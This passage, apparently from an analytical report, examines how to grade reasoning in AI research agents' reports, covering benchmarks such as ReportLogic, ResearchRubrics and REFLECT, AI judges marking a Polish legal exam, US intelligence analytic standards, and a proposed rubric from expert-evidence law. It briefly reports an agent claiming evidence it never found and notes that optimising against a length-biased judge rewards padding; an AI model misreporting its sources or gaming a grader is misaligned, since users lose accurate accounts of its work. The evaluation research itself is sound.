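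A developer who trained a research agent to score well with such a judge would probably get longer reports with no better reasoning. ReportLogic doesn't show how a short, careful report would do against a long one, because the researchers told every model to write at least 3,000 words in English or 6,000 characters in Chinese. A grader could guard against the bias by comparing reports of similar length, or by cutting the repetition from the longer report and comparing them again.

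Extra cautious wording had the weakest effect of the five surface changes. That is reassuring, since an agent could otherwise do better on qualifiers just by adding "may" and "possibly" throughout its report.

### What a ranking leaves open

ReportLogic ranks reports but sets no pass mark. Suppose one hospital report predicts an 8% rise in output and gives no reason for applying the software firms' result to hospitals. Another makes the same prediction and adds that rested people work faster everywhere. The second should rank higher on warrants, but the hospital's managers shouldn't rely on either. LogicJudge's output format allows a verdict of "both bad", but Zhao and colleagues don't report how accurately LogicJudge uses it.

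Wu and colleagues raise this problem in *CompareDR* and add absolute scores for whether a report answers the question and supports its claims. But all 98 of their criteria for reasoning compare two reports. They also tried scoring each report separately from 1 to 5, and tested whether an AI judge could tell if a revision had made a report better, worse or neither. For revisions aimed at reasoning, the judge was right 48% of the time with separate scores and 57% with the original method, so an absolute standard for reasoning is evidently harder to apply than a comparison. Even with the original method, the judge recognized only 47.5% of the changes that made a report worse, compared with 80% of all improvements.

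Another weakness is that a model writes the specific questions. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that AI judges chose the better of two answers about 27 percentage points more often with rubrics written by people than with rubrics written by models. The researchers had picked these pairs of answers for their difficulty. The people wrote their rubrics from the instructions alone, so the answers couldn't influence them. Claude saw both reports before it wrote ReportLogic's questions. That helps it find the particular leap in a report, but it could also lead it to build the question around something one report happens to do well. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that rubrics vary significantly from one model to another, so a different model might also have asked different questions. ReportLogic's annotators checked that each question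 was clear and matched its dimension, but a clear question can still miss the main flaw.

The decision to set facts aside has a larger drawback, because a grader who reads only the report can miss a bad inference. Kennedy's testimony in *EcoFactor* would probably have scored well on warrants, since a rate that three other companies agreed to pay is good evidence of what Google would have paid. The fault is visible only in the licenses. Similarly, a grader can see the leap in the hospital report only because the report mentions that its 8% came from software firms. If it had just said "firms", the grader would have had to open the source to find the leap.

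The models also date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 wrote some of the reports that people graded, and newer judges may overlook fewer defects than o3 did. Better judges won't change the kappa figures, which measure agreement among human graders. But those figures could fall if newer models make subtler mistakes that graders find harder to agree about.

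## ResearchRubrics and REFLECT: how well AI judges apply rubrics

A model wrote the specific questions in ReportLogic, but people wrote the criteria in *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *ResearchRubrics* has 2,593 criteria for 101 research questions, on subjects from business plans to history. Each question has between 20 and 43 criteria. One person drafted them, a second reviewed them until both were satisfied, and a third made the final changes. The project took more than 2,800 hours. The writers were skilled at designing and evaluating tasks and chose subjects they were familiar with, but they weren't necessarily specialists.

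Each criterion has a weight from −5 to +5. Positive weights reward something a report should do, and negative weights penalize a fault. A weight of 4 or 5 in either direction makes the criterion mandatory, while the rest are optional. The grader decides whether the report satisfies each criterion fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0), and then calculates:

score = sum of (weight × satisfaction) / sum of the positive weights

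One question asks whether social media has done society more good than harm. Sharma and colleagues use three of its criteria to show how the scoring works, both with partial credit and with yes/no grading, which treats "partly" as "no":

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points with partial credit | Points with yes/no grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies at least five areas of society | +5 | Satisfied | 5 | 5 |
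| Discusses a policy or regulatory response | +3 | Not satisfied | 0 | 0 |
| Makes blanket statements without citations | −4 | Partly satisfied | −2 | 0 |
| Total | | | 3 | 5 |
| Score (total divided by 8) | | | 37.5% | 62.5% |

Yes/no grading gives the higher score here because it does not penalize a fault the report only partly committed. Across the whole benchmark, however, it lowers scores because reports get no credit for criteria they only partly meet.

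With a full set of criteria, even a disastrous fault can have little effect on the score. Suppose the rubric for the hospital's four-day week had 25 positive criteria worth 3 points each, and one worth −5 for predicting a rise in output without good grounds. A report that met every positive criterion but made that prediction would score 70/75, or 93%. Sharma and colleagues reserve −4 and −5 for errors as serious as those that invalidate a report's reasoning, but their formula can't fail a report for making one. By contrast, failing a single requirement of Rule 702 is enough to exclude an opinion.

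### Where research agents lost points

When Sharma and colleagues published their results, Google's agent had the highest average score, at 67.7% with partial credit. OpenAI's agent scored 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%.

Sharma and colleagues mainly blame missed implicit context and inadequate reasoning about retrieved information. Their figures support the first explanation more strongly. Implicit criteria cover what a well-informed reader would expect without asking, such as the side effects of a medical treatment. They accounted for 45% to 49% of the failed criteria in an average task, though they make up 39% of all criteria. Criteria about connecting information from several sources accounted for 25% to 29% of failures in the tasks that had any.

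That second category is the closest to poor reasoning about retrieved material, which might therefore explain about a quarter of the failures in those tasks. But a report can also fail these criteria by listing findings without connecting them, and the benchmark doesn't separate that fault from drawing a conclusion the findings don't support.

The paper also overstates one of its results. It describes a "universal performance collapse" on questions that need a long chain of reasoning, but the agents' scores fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points between the shallowest and deepest questions. Google's agent, for example, fell from 71.9% to 66.1%.

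Newer results on these criteria are scarce, and there seem to be no published ResearchRubrics scores for the strongest models of late 2026. *Dr.Credit* (2026) reports 58.0% for the newer model Kimi K3 with search tools, compared with the original yes/no scores of 61.5% for Google's agent and 59.7% for OpenAI's. The lower score doesn't show that progress has stopped, because Kimi K3 used the researchers' own tools and the grading may have differed. On a related benchmark, *DeepResearch Bench II*, agents must rediscover the findings of a review article they aren't allowed to read, and the top score on Mercor's leaderboard is 56.1%.

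### Partial credit and reworded criteria

Sharma and colleagues tested AI grading by comparing the verdicts of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with those of nine people on 303 reports. They measured agreement with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. Unlike kappa, macro F1 doesn't correct for agreement that occurs by chance.

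Agreement was 0.72 to 0.76 with yes/no grading and 0.53 to 0.57 with partial credit. The lower likelihood of matching by chance with three options instead of two explains only part of the drop. If graders had used every verdict equally often and mistakes were evenly spread, the average results would correspond to kappas (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.46 and 0.32.

A disagreement over "partly" also matters less, because it changes the score by only half the criterion's weight. Still, the rubric's writer can often avoid the problem by splitting a criterion in two. A grader could ask whether the hospital report discloses that the 8% came from software firms, and separately whether it explains why that figure should apply to a hospital.

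The wording of the criteria also affected yes/no agreement. Adding a few short examples to each criterion raised agreement by 0.01 to 0.03. When a language model expanded the criteria, agreement fell to between 0.51 and 0.56, barely better than guessing.

Sharma and colleagues think the expanded criteria drifted from the original meaning. That is likely, since they prompted the model to "add any information that may be missing", which invites new requirements. The human graders had presumably used the original criteria, so the AI judges were grading against different ones. This is a good reason not to let a model rewrite an expert's criteria unchecked, but it doesn't show that AI judges can't apply detailed criteria.

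Allowing for category size, people and AI judges disagreed slightly more about references and about combining sources than about most other categories. The judges saw only the report, so they couldn't check its sources the way a citation audit does.

### How REFLECT planted errors

A high level of agreement can hide errors that people and AI judges both miss. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, avoided this problem by planting errors themselves:

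1. They collected final reports and step-by-step records of research agents' work, and checked that the passage they planned to edit didn't already contain the error.
2. A language model rewrote that passage to introduce one type of error and left everything else unchanged.
3. Automatic filters removed failed edits, such as those that made no real difference.
4. Two people with graduate-level expertise confirmed that the new version contained the error, that the original didn't, and that the edit had caused no other major fault. Their kappa was 0.86, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

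This produced 472 pairs. Fourteen models scored both versions separately, and a model succeeded only if it gave the original a strictly higher score. The table shows the best result that any model achieved for each type of error when it scored the whole record or report:

| Location | Error | Pairs | Best detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Reviewing results without noticing what is missing | 40 | 57.5% |
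| Reasoning | Repeating much the same search | 29 | 48.3% |
| Reasoning | Ignoring or inventing evidence | 71 | 38.0% |
| Tool use | Choosing the wrong tool | 11 | 90.9% |
| Tool use | Faulty search terms or irrelevant results | 67 | 59.7% |
| Tool use | Claims that the retrieved sources don't support | 54 | 51.9% |
| Final report | Incomplete or off-topic content | 58 | 43.1% |
| Final report | Unsupported conclusions, bad citations or invented facts | 83 | 51.8% |
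| Final report | Poor writing | 30 | 50.0% |
| Final report | Contradictions and gaps in reasoning | 29 | 65.5% |

No single model achieved all of these rates. GPT-5.3-Codex was the best overall on final reports, at 47.5%.

Ties counted as failures, so a judge could score below 50% without being worse than a coin flip. In the published rubric prompts, judges gave whole-number scores from 1 to 5, so one altered sentence might not change any of them. Some edits were also trivial, such as changing "admits" to "admit", and overlooking that did little harm. But another edit replaced selenate with selenite, a different selenium compound, in a claim about fertilizing crops, which could matter a great deal.

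Unsupported conclusions made up 28 of the 83 pairs in their row, and Wang and colleagues show the detection rate for those 28 only in a chart without exact figures. In one example, the original report listed how a United Nations water target connects to health, farming, energy and other goals. The altered version still claimed the connections exist but replaced the list with a vague statement that the research agrees.

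That edit removed the evidence for a claim. The hospital report has plenty of evidence, but most of it is about something else. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) points out that a claim with the wrong scope is not "unsupported", so a metric for support won't detect it. REFLECT's rates are therefore probably weak evidence of how well AI judges recognize a poor fit between evidence and claim.

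Judges did better when they scored a single passage with a rubric. On final reports, this raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate from 32.5% to 56.9% and GPT-5.4's from 38.0% to 55.3%. Without a rubric, their rates on single passages were only 23.2% and 34.8%. But the researchers already knew which passage contained the error. In practice, someone would have to run the judge on every passage, and the test doesn't show how often it would flag passages without errors. Judges were better at noticing that a report had gone off topic when they scored the whole report.

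Records of an agent's work can also reveal faults that aren't visible in its report. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that was asked whether one fruit-fly gene regulates another. It repeatedly failed to open the relevant papers and relied on snippets from search results. Its answer then claimed that "recent large-scale genomic experiments" confirmed its conclusion, though it had found no such experiments. One snippet did report that increasing the first gene's activity hadn't appeared to affect the second, which would have justified a narrower conclusion.

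### Checking one criterion at a time

AI judges do much better when they have a specific question to answer. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, gave each judge a research report and one criterion, and asked whether the report satisfied it. They did this for 1,615 criteria, some of them from ResearchRubrics. Two groups of people had independently labeled these criteria, along with 843 for coding tasks, and agreed with a kappa of 0.81. The researchers then resolved the disagreements.

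The scores below are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of satisfied criteria the judge accepts and the percentage of unsatisfied criteria it rejects. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Overall | Format | Numbers | Logic | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 95.6% | 93.8% | 95.7% | 93.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 91.2% | 90.3% |
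| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 95.1% | 93.3% | 86.4% | 91.0% |

The two groups of people averaged 94.5%, so Gemini did about as well, even though the comparison favored the people, whose own verdicts determined most of the final labels. On coding tasks, where the records are about seven times as long, the best judge scored 89.4%.

The same Gemini model detected only 32.5% of the errors in REFLECT's final reports. The two percentages measure different things, but the gap is probably mainly because Peng and colleagues told the judge what to look for. In REFLECT, the judge had to detect errors without being told what they were, and lower a general score because of them.

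Peng and colleagues also removed criteria that were subjective, combined several conditions or depended on missing information. They would probably have removed a question like "Is this explanation convincing?" Their logic score therefore measures whether a judge can find a particular piece of reasoning in a report, not whether it can tell if that reasoning is sound.

The judges made two typical mistakes. Sometimes they accepted partial evidence. For example, Gemini accepted a report's claim that it kept to the years 2019 to 2023 and missed the older evidence in it. At other times they added requirements, as when Claude rejected a report that described GitHub's filters for copied code because the report didn't explicitly call them a necessary safeguard.

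The three leading models mostly made mistakes on different criteria, with an average overlap of only 16.1%. A grader could therefore run two or three different models and have a person check the criteria they disagree on. Asking the same model several times and taking the majority verdict raised scores on research reports by at most 1.2 points, because a majority vote can't correct a mistake that the model usually makes.

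### An AI judge marks a Polish legal exam

Legal writing shows what can happen when an AI judge has to assess the quality of an argument. For Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, three models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment in a sample case and need at least 50 points out of 100. The official examiners marked the models' judgments, and so did GPT-4o, which had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis:

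| | GPT-4.1: examiners / GPT-4o | Claude 4 Sonnet: examiners / GPT-4o | Bielik: examiners / GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Use of legal provisions | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Logic | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

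The examiners failed all three models, but GPT-4o would have passed them all easily. It also barely distinguished the best judgment from the one by Bielik, a small Polish model whose work the examiners considered bad enough to disqualify. GPT-4o and the examiners disagreed most about legal provisions. Claude had cited articles that don't exist, and the examiners thought GPT-4.1 had invented a problem that wasn't in the case.

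GPT-4o was given the correct analysis, so a missing reference answer can't explain its lenient grading. It seems to have rewarded judgments that looked professional. The examiners admitted that they too had found the texts convincing at first.

The study covers only three judgments and one judge that is now old. The examiners also knew that AI had written the texts, which may have made them harsher about logic or style. Their knowing this can't explain the nonexistent articles, though.

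Later evidence from human rights law is harder to interpret. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, AI judges' scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). But the human graders' agreement with each other on comprehensiveness was barely above chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.09). The weak correlation is therefore partly due to the graders' disagreement, which made their average too unstable to expect any judge to match it closely.

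### Which criteria still need an expert

The evidence suggests dividing the work on the hospital report roughly like this:

| Question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the report disclose that the 8% came from software firms? | An AI judge |
| Does the software study contain the 8% figure? | An AI judge with the study's text |
| Does the report give a reason for applying that figure to hospitals? | An AI judge, with a person checking a sample |
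| Is that reason good enough? | Someone who knows how hospitals work |
| Does the report have a serious flaw that the rubric doesn't mention? | An expert, perhaps with AI suggestions |

AI judges are fairly dependable on the second kind of question when they have the right text to compare. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) found substantial agreement between people and automated checks on whether research agents' statements and citations matched their sources. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), an AI judge decided whether reported software flaws matched known ones, and agreed with two security researchers in 48 of 50 cases.

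The third question needs more care because a judge may fill in a missing reason itself, as o3 seemed to do with missing warrants. Asking the judge to quote the reason would make its verdict easier to check.

These limits may not all apply to the newest models. REFLECT's judges date from spring 2026 or earlier, and there seem to be no published reruns with late-2026 models. However, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that upgrading the judge model did not uniformly improve reliability, so anyone who switches judges should test the new one on reports that people have already graded.

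Small differences in AI-judged scores also deserve caution. In *RubricAtlas* (2026), two AI judges ranked Claude first among ten research agents, but its leads of 2.0 and 1.0 points were small enough to be due to chance.

An expert can save a lot of time by writing criteria instead of grading every report. Once someone points out how a hospital ward differs from a software firm, an AI judge can check whether each new report on the four-day week addresses that difference. The expert then has to read only the reports' explanations.

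## Intelligence analysis: a reasoning standard turned into a rating scale

Like AI research agents, US intelligence analysts draw conclusions from many imperfect sources. Since the late 2000s, their agencies have scored reports against a common list of standards, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, first issued the directive in 2007. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) is the main revision, and the director approved the standards again in June 2023, according to the official page *IC Analytic Standards*.

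The directive followed two failures. The agencies did not foresee the attacks of September 11, 2001, and a year later they wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In December 2004 Congress gave the new director of national intelligence 180 days to make someone responsible for the quality of finished reports. That duty is now in the US Code under *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity* (2015). A presidential commission later criticized the agencies for not making clear how much of their Iraq analysis rested on assumptions.

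Critics think Congress was addressing the wrong problem. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman recount one of the critics' examples in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*. An informant known as Curve Ball was the main source for the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The only American intelligence official who had met him doubted his credibility and told the CIA. A CIA manager replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said", though he accepted that they owed someone a sentence or two of warning. Better reasoning standards might have put that warning in the report but couldn't have made anyone act on it.

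### What the directive asks of a report

The directive has nine "tradecraft" standards. A report should:

1. describe the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methods
2. express and explain the uncertainty in its major judgments
3. distinguish underlying information from assumptions and judgments
4. analyze alternatives
5. show why it matters to its readers and address the implications
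6. use clear and logical argumentation
7. explain how its judgments differ from earlier ones, or that they haven't changed
8. make accurate judgments
9. use effective visual information where appropriate

The standard on assumptions comes closest to requiring Toulmin's warrant. ODNI defines an assumption as a supposition used to frame or support an argument, and a judgment as a conclusion based on information, analysis and assumptions. Analysts should state an assumption explicitly if the argument depends on it or if it fills an important gap in the information. They should also explain how the judgment would change if the assumption were wrong. The report on the hospital's four-day week would have to state its assumption that hospitals respond like software firms, and explain that the 8% figure has no basis without it.

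For uncertainty, analysts choose their words from a fixed scale and should preferably keep to one column of terms:

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
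| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

An analyst's confidence is separate from the likelihood because it describes how good the basis for the judgment is. Someone who has tested a coin thousands of times can be highly confident that heads has an even chance, while someone who knows nothing about two candidates might also give each an even chance of winning, but with low confidence. Analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could easily confuse them. Analysts should also say what causes the uncertainty and what new information would change it.

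To analyze alternatives, an analyst has to identify other plausible hypotheses and assess them, including their likelihood and assumptions. This goes further than the courts' question about obvious alternative explanations because it also covers possible future outcomes. The hospital report would need to address whether winter had made the ward busier and whether a shorter week might lower output.

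Under the standard on logic, a report should open with a clear main message, support its judgments with relevant information and coherent reasoning, use unambiguous language, be internally consistent, and acknowledge significant contrary information. One grade therefore covers fit, missing warrants, contradictions and selective use of evidence, so a low mark could reflect a problem with any of them.

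### From standards to grades

ODNI's graders use a 26-page document called the Rating Scale, which Van Gelder (2019) describes in *The ODNI Rating Scale issues abound*. Each standard has a definition, about a page of guidance, and instructions for four levels: poor (0), fair (1), good (2) and excellent (3). The accuracy standard instead uses the levels "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned". Two people assess each report and agree on its grades, and a third person then checks them. The graders also write comments explaining each grade.

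The Rating Scale isn't public, but people who used a lightly adapted version for *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) described problems with its grades. One had trouble telling "fair" from "good" because the choice was between "little detail" and "considerable" detail. One sentence was obviously little, but three or four seemed to be neither, and the rater wanted "a third option in between". Another complained that a report got "fair" if it stated a probability without explaining it, but lost marks if it tried to explain the probability and got it wrong, so an analyst who knew this would have a reason to leave the explanation out.

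The Rating Scale has no rule for combining the grades into a total. Adding them would have the same weakness as ResearchRubrics' formula, since a report with terrible logic and top marks on the other seven numbered standards would score 21 out of 24, or 88%. Multiplying them would fix that but would also give zero to a well-argued report with poor charts. Van Gelder prefers to use rules, a suggestion from Mark Burgman, one of the researchers behind *Better Together*. For example, a report could be excellent overall only if its logic was excellent and everything else was at least good.

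### How far raters agreed

Marcoci and colleagues recruited 15 raters in Melbourne. All had a research degree in the humanities or were studying for one, and all had experience marking essays, but none had used the directive before. In two hours of training, they graded sample reports and discussed their differences until they agreed on how to apply the criteria. Each then graded the same 64 reports over four days without discussing them.

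The reports answered four invented intelligence problems that came with all the information needed to solve them. The writers included junior intelligence analysts, members of the team developing the online platform used to write them, and people recruited through Facebook. The researchers dropped the standard about changes from earlier judgments because the reports had no predecessors.

Agreement was measured with the intraclass correlation, which suits numerical scores better than kappa does. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports rather than between the raters. A value of 1 means the raters agree perfectly.

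| Raters averaged | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

With one rater, more than 60% of the variation in total scores had nothing to do with which report was being graded. Marcoci and colleagues call this poor and recommend at least three raters, whose average score was just reliable enough by a common rule of thumb. However, that reliability ranged from about 0.42 to 0.80 depending on which three raters were used.

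Dropping the standard on visual information helped almost as much as doubling the number of raters. Without it, three raters reached 0.76. Raters did not think visuals were essential to good reasoning, and it was unclear how to grade visuals for problems like these.

A single person's grades for logic had poor to fair reliability at best. But people agreed fairly well about warrants in ReportLogic, probably in part because they were only comparing two reports.

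How closely graders need to agree depends on how the scores will be used. Riehle (2025), who ran a similar program at the Defense Department, writes in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* that the Defense Intelligence Agency reports its scores in aggregate to find out where analysts need more training. Random disagreements mostly cancel out over hundreds of reports, so the agency can tolerate more of them than a hospital manager who has one AI report and one grader.

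It is also uncertain how well these results apply to ODNI's own graders. Those graders have more experience than the study's, but real intelligence reports are harder to assess. They also discuss their grades, while the study averaged independent ones. Discussion can correct an oversight, but it can also let the more forceful grader decide the grade.

### Why averaging can't fix a shared mistake

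Averaging works because raters' individual errors partly cancel out, while real differences between the reports remain. If one rater's reliability is r, the standard formula for the average of n raters is:

reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r at 0.366, this gives 0.63 for three raters and 0.90 for fifteen, close to what the study found.

The formula counts anything that raters consistently respond to as a real difference, even if it has nothing to do with reasoning. Suppose half of the consistent variation in scores comes from the quality of the reasoning and half from neat headings, which all the raters like. If headings and reasoning are unrelated, one rater's scores would correlate at 0.43 with the quality of the reasoning. Averaging the scores of 15 raters would raise that to 0.67. As more raters were added, the reliability would approach 1, but the correlation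 could not rise above 0.71.

One rater in *Better Together* felt that the criteria "rewarded just putting headings and separating information", even when a report did it badly. Others described "box-ticking", in which a report earned marks for including something, regardless of its quality. A report could also score well for a clear message that didn't answer the question.

A language model can easily express uncertainty in the right form. *R0002/2026-03-13/C001 — Assessment* (2026), an apparently AI-written check of a claim about the directive, gives a likelihood from the official scale, a separate confidence level and a reason for that confidence. It then states, with high confidence, that "remote" is not the directive's term for the lowest probabilities, although the directive lists it as one of two terms for them. A grader who checked only that these elements were present would probably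 give the assessment a good mark for expressing uncertainty.

Rising scores are hard to interpret for the same reason. Bishop (2024) reports in *Benchmarking Best Practices* that the agencies' own evaluators have rated analysis steadily higher. But ODNI has handed out tens of thousands of laminated cards listing the standards, so analysts may be reasoning better, may have learned what evaluators look for, or both.

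The best evidence that the scale measures reasoning comes from *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*. Postgraduate students in London used the scale to grade reports on problems with known solutions, and the researchers compared their grades with ratings by people who knew the problems well. In the first experiment the students had no training. In the second, small groups spent 45 minutes agreeing on grades for a practice report before they graded anything on their own:

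| | No training | Practice in groups |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of three students' combined scores | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Correlation with the expert ratings | 0.29 | 0.61 |

Part of this apparently large improvement may not be real. For the second experiment, Marcoci and colleagues chose the reports on which students had disagreed most in the first. Some of that disagreement was presumably due to chance, so agreement would probably have risen on a second try even without practice. Students who had practiced together also graded the same report, so they may have learned to agree only with each other. The second reliability figure comes from only ten reports, and its margin of error runs from below zero to 0.89.

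Practice also helped least with the most important criteria, logic and how well reports described their sources. Students still disagreed substantially about these, although they came closer together on uncertainty and alternatives. The "experts" were members of the research project, so the correlation shows that two groups had similar opinions. That is some evidence of validity, but weaker than a test with planted errors like REFLECT's.

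Van Gelder, who worked on the same project, thinks graders could save effort by looking for faults. To grade a report's handling of alternatives under the Rating Scale, they have to work out the plausible alternatives and what each one assumes, which can be as much work as writing the report. In *What might an alternative to the ODNI Rating Scale be like* (2019), he credits his colleague Ashley Barnett with a "stress test" in which a report loses marks only for specific problems. Hunt Lab's *AAR training course* describes how this became a training program for Australian intelligence managers. The method probably suits experts, who can often see quickly where an argument is weak, but less knowledgeable graders might find nothing wrong and give a bad report full marks.

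### Whether better-graded reports are more accurate

The directive lists accuracy as a standard, but Riehle says ODNI's graders usually leave it out because it is so hard to determine. Even the three levels in the Rating Scale describe how clear and definite a report's judgments are, not whether they turned out to be right.

ODNI has sometimes checked accuracy separately. In a declassified 2016 report, its evaluators found that 87% of the intelligence community's judgments about the future "tested accurate", compared with about 56% for the Office of Naval Intelligence. But 45% of all judgments were "unclear". Mandel and Barnes also found high accuracy in Canadian intelligence forecasts, with 5% false negatives and 7% false positives, although only 80% of the forecasts were clear enough to check. Neither result shows whether reports with better reasoning grades were more accurate.

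The most direct evidence that outstanding tradecraft is correlated with accuracy is second-hand. The historian Richard Immerman wrote in 2011 that a small set of studies seemed to show this correlation, but Marcoci and colleagues could not get access to the studies. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who study forecasting, have called intelligence agencies' reliance on process standards a "massive institutional bet" that following them leads to accurate judgments.

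Part of the difficulty is deciding what to count. In 1951 British officials reviewed 36 of their assessments of communist intentions and found 25 correct, three incorrect and eight "not yet proved incorrect". That count doesn't show that they had completely missed the Berlin blockade and North Korea's attack on South Korea. A warning can also prevent the attack it predicts. If a government prepares because of a report and the enemy then backs down, the report will look wrong.

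A single case can't show whether better reasoning makes forecasts more accurate, because poorly argued predictions also come true sometimes. In 1990 American analysts correctly predicted that Yugoslavia would break up violently, in a report that Riehle thinks would have scored well on most of the standards. If well-reasoned forecasts were right 70% of the time and badly reasoned ones 60%, researchers would need about 350 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to grade the reasoning before anyone knew the outcomes.

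## What the cases share, and a rubric built from them

Judges publish their reasons, so anyone can see what fault they found in an expert's opinion and what they had to look at to find it. This table compares ten disputes over expert evidence:

| Dispute | Alleged fault | Who exposed it | What they needed to see | Did others agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Daubert*, second appeal | Evidence that a drug could cause birth defects, used to show that it caused these ones | Appeals court | The testimony and the legal question | Later courts did, but the doubled-risk test is wrong as a general rule |
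| *Joiner* | Results from infant mice and other exposures, applied to one man | Trial judge and the companies | Excerpts from the studies | Appeals court no, Supreme Court yes |
| *Kumho Tire* | A two-sign rule that nobody had validated | Opposing lawyers | The engineer's answers to questions | Supreme Court yes |
| *Milward* | Five lines of evidence, each inconclusive | Trial judge | All five lines | Appeals court no |
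| *Deepwater Horizon* | Studies of different oil, exposures and illnesses | Trial judge | The studies beside the workers' circumstances | Appeals court yes |
| *EcoFactor* | One company's belief, presented as three companies' agreement | Appeals court | The full text of the licenses | Eight judges of ten |
| Acetaminophen: Baccarelli | Standards that changed with the result | Trial judge | Many studies side by side | Appeals court mostly no |
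| Acetaminophen: Louie | A misread average | Both courts | The studies | Yes |
| *Celsius* | An expert who had not checked his sources | The court | The expert's testimony | The expert admitted it |
| 3M | A conclusion chosen before the report existed | Opposing side | The prompts | The prompts leave little room for doubt |

The courts disagreed over *Joiner*, *Milward* and Baccarelli, each time about whether a body of research supported a claim about causes. They mostly agreed when the fault lay in the wording of a document or in the expert's own answers. Graders can probably expect the same pattern. The table may understate how often judges agree, though, because people tend to appeal close rulings.

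In nearly every dispute, someone needed more than the expert's finished opinion to find the fault. So anyone grading an AI report needs the user's prompt and the text of the report's main sources, as well as the report itself.

### Six items and their scores

The grader first copies the report's main conclusion word for word, then finds the evidence it depends on. All six items below are about that conclusion, so accurate background facts earn no credit.

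| Item | Legal origin | Question for the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Source fidelity | *EcoFactor*, *Kohls* | Do the sources say what the report claims they say? |
| Sufficiency | Rule 702(b), *Stephens* | If the evidence were about exactly the right question, would there be enough of it? |
| Fit | Rule 702(a), *Daubert* | Is the evidence about the same kind of people, cause and outcome as the conclusion? |
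| Stated warrant | *Joiner*, Rule 702(d) | Can you quote a reason from the report why this evidence supports this conclusion? |
| Alternatives addressed | The 2000 committee note | Does the report deal with obvious other explanations and the strongest contrary evidence? |
| Strength of the conclusion | The 2023 committee note | Is the conclusion worded no more strongly than the evidence allows? |

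Each item earns 0, 1 or 2:

| Item | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source fidelity | A source that the conclusion needs is invented or contradicts the report | The report leaves out a detail that weakens the evidence | The report is accurate and includes the details that matter |
| Sufficiency | There is little beyond assertion, or a necessary figure is missing | There is real evidence with a clear weakness, such as no comparison group | There is enough for a claim of this kind |
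| Fit | The main evidence differs in ways that could change the result, and the report ignores this | The evidence partly matches, or the report has some evidence that it carries over | The evidence matches, or the report shows that the differences don't matter |
| Stated warrant | The report gives no reason | It gives a reason without support | It supports the reason, or the field takes the reason for granted |
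| Alternatives addressed | The report mentions none | It mentions them without answering them | It answers them, using the same standards as for favorable evidence |
| Strength of the conclusion | The author would have to change the claim itself | A small change of wording would fix it | The wording matches the evidence |

The "if" in the sufficiency question stops a grader from penalizing evidence twice for being about the wrong thing. Fit and warrant still overlap, because a report that shows why its evidence applies in a new setting will score well on both.

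As an exception, a report doesn't have to state warrants that its field takes for granted. An expert will sometimes have to decide which warrants those are, and therefore whether the score is 0 or 2.

Nobody has tested these six items together. The hardest decisions will probably be between a 1 and a 2 on warrants and alternatives, where the grader has to judge how good an explanation is.

### An English checklist that asks how safe an inference is

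Criminal courts in England and Wales have a checklist that addresses inferences more directly than Rule 702 does. *Criminal Practice Directions 2023* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2023) lists nine factors a court may consider when deciding whether an expert's opinion is reliable. The third, which applies to any opinion that relies on an inference from findings, is "whether the opinion properly explains how safe or unsafe the inference is", by reference to statistical significance or in other appropriate terms.

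Under Rule 702, a judge decides whether the gap between the evidence and the conclusion is too wide, but here the expert also has to describe the gap. An expert on the hospital's four-day week could write that it is unsafe to generalize from software firms to wards, because wards need staff all night. That sentence would help the managers even if they knew nothing about research methods.

Other factors on the list correspond to items in the rubric, including the extent and quality of the data and whether the expert took account of all relevant information. If experts disagree, the court asks where this expert's view falls in the range of opinion and whether the expert has properly explained preferring it. A grader can ask the same when checking how a report handles alternatives, since a report may describe a minority view accurately without mentioning that most specialists reject it.

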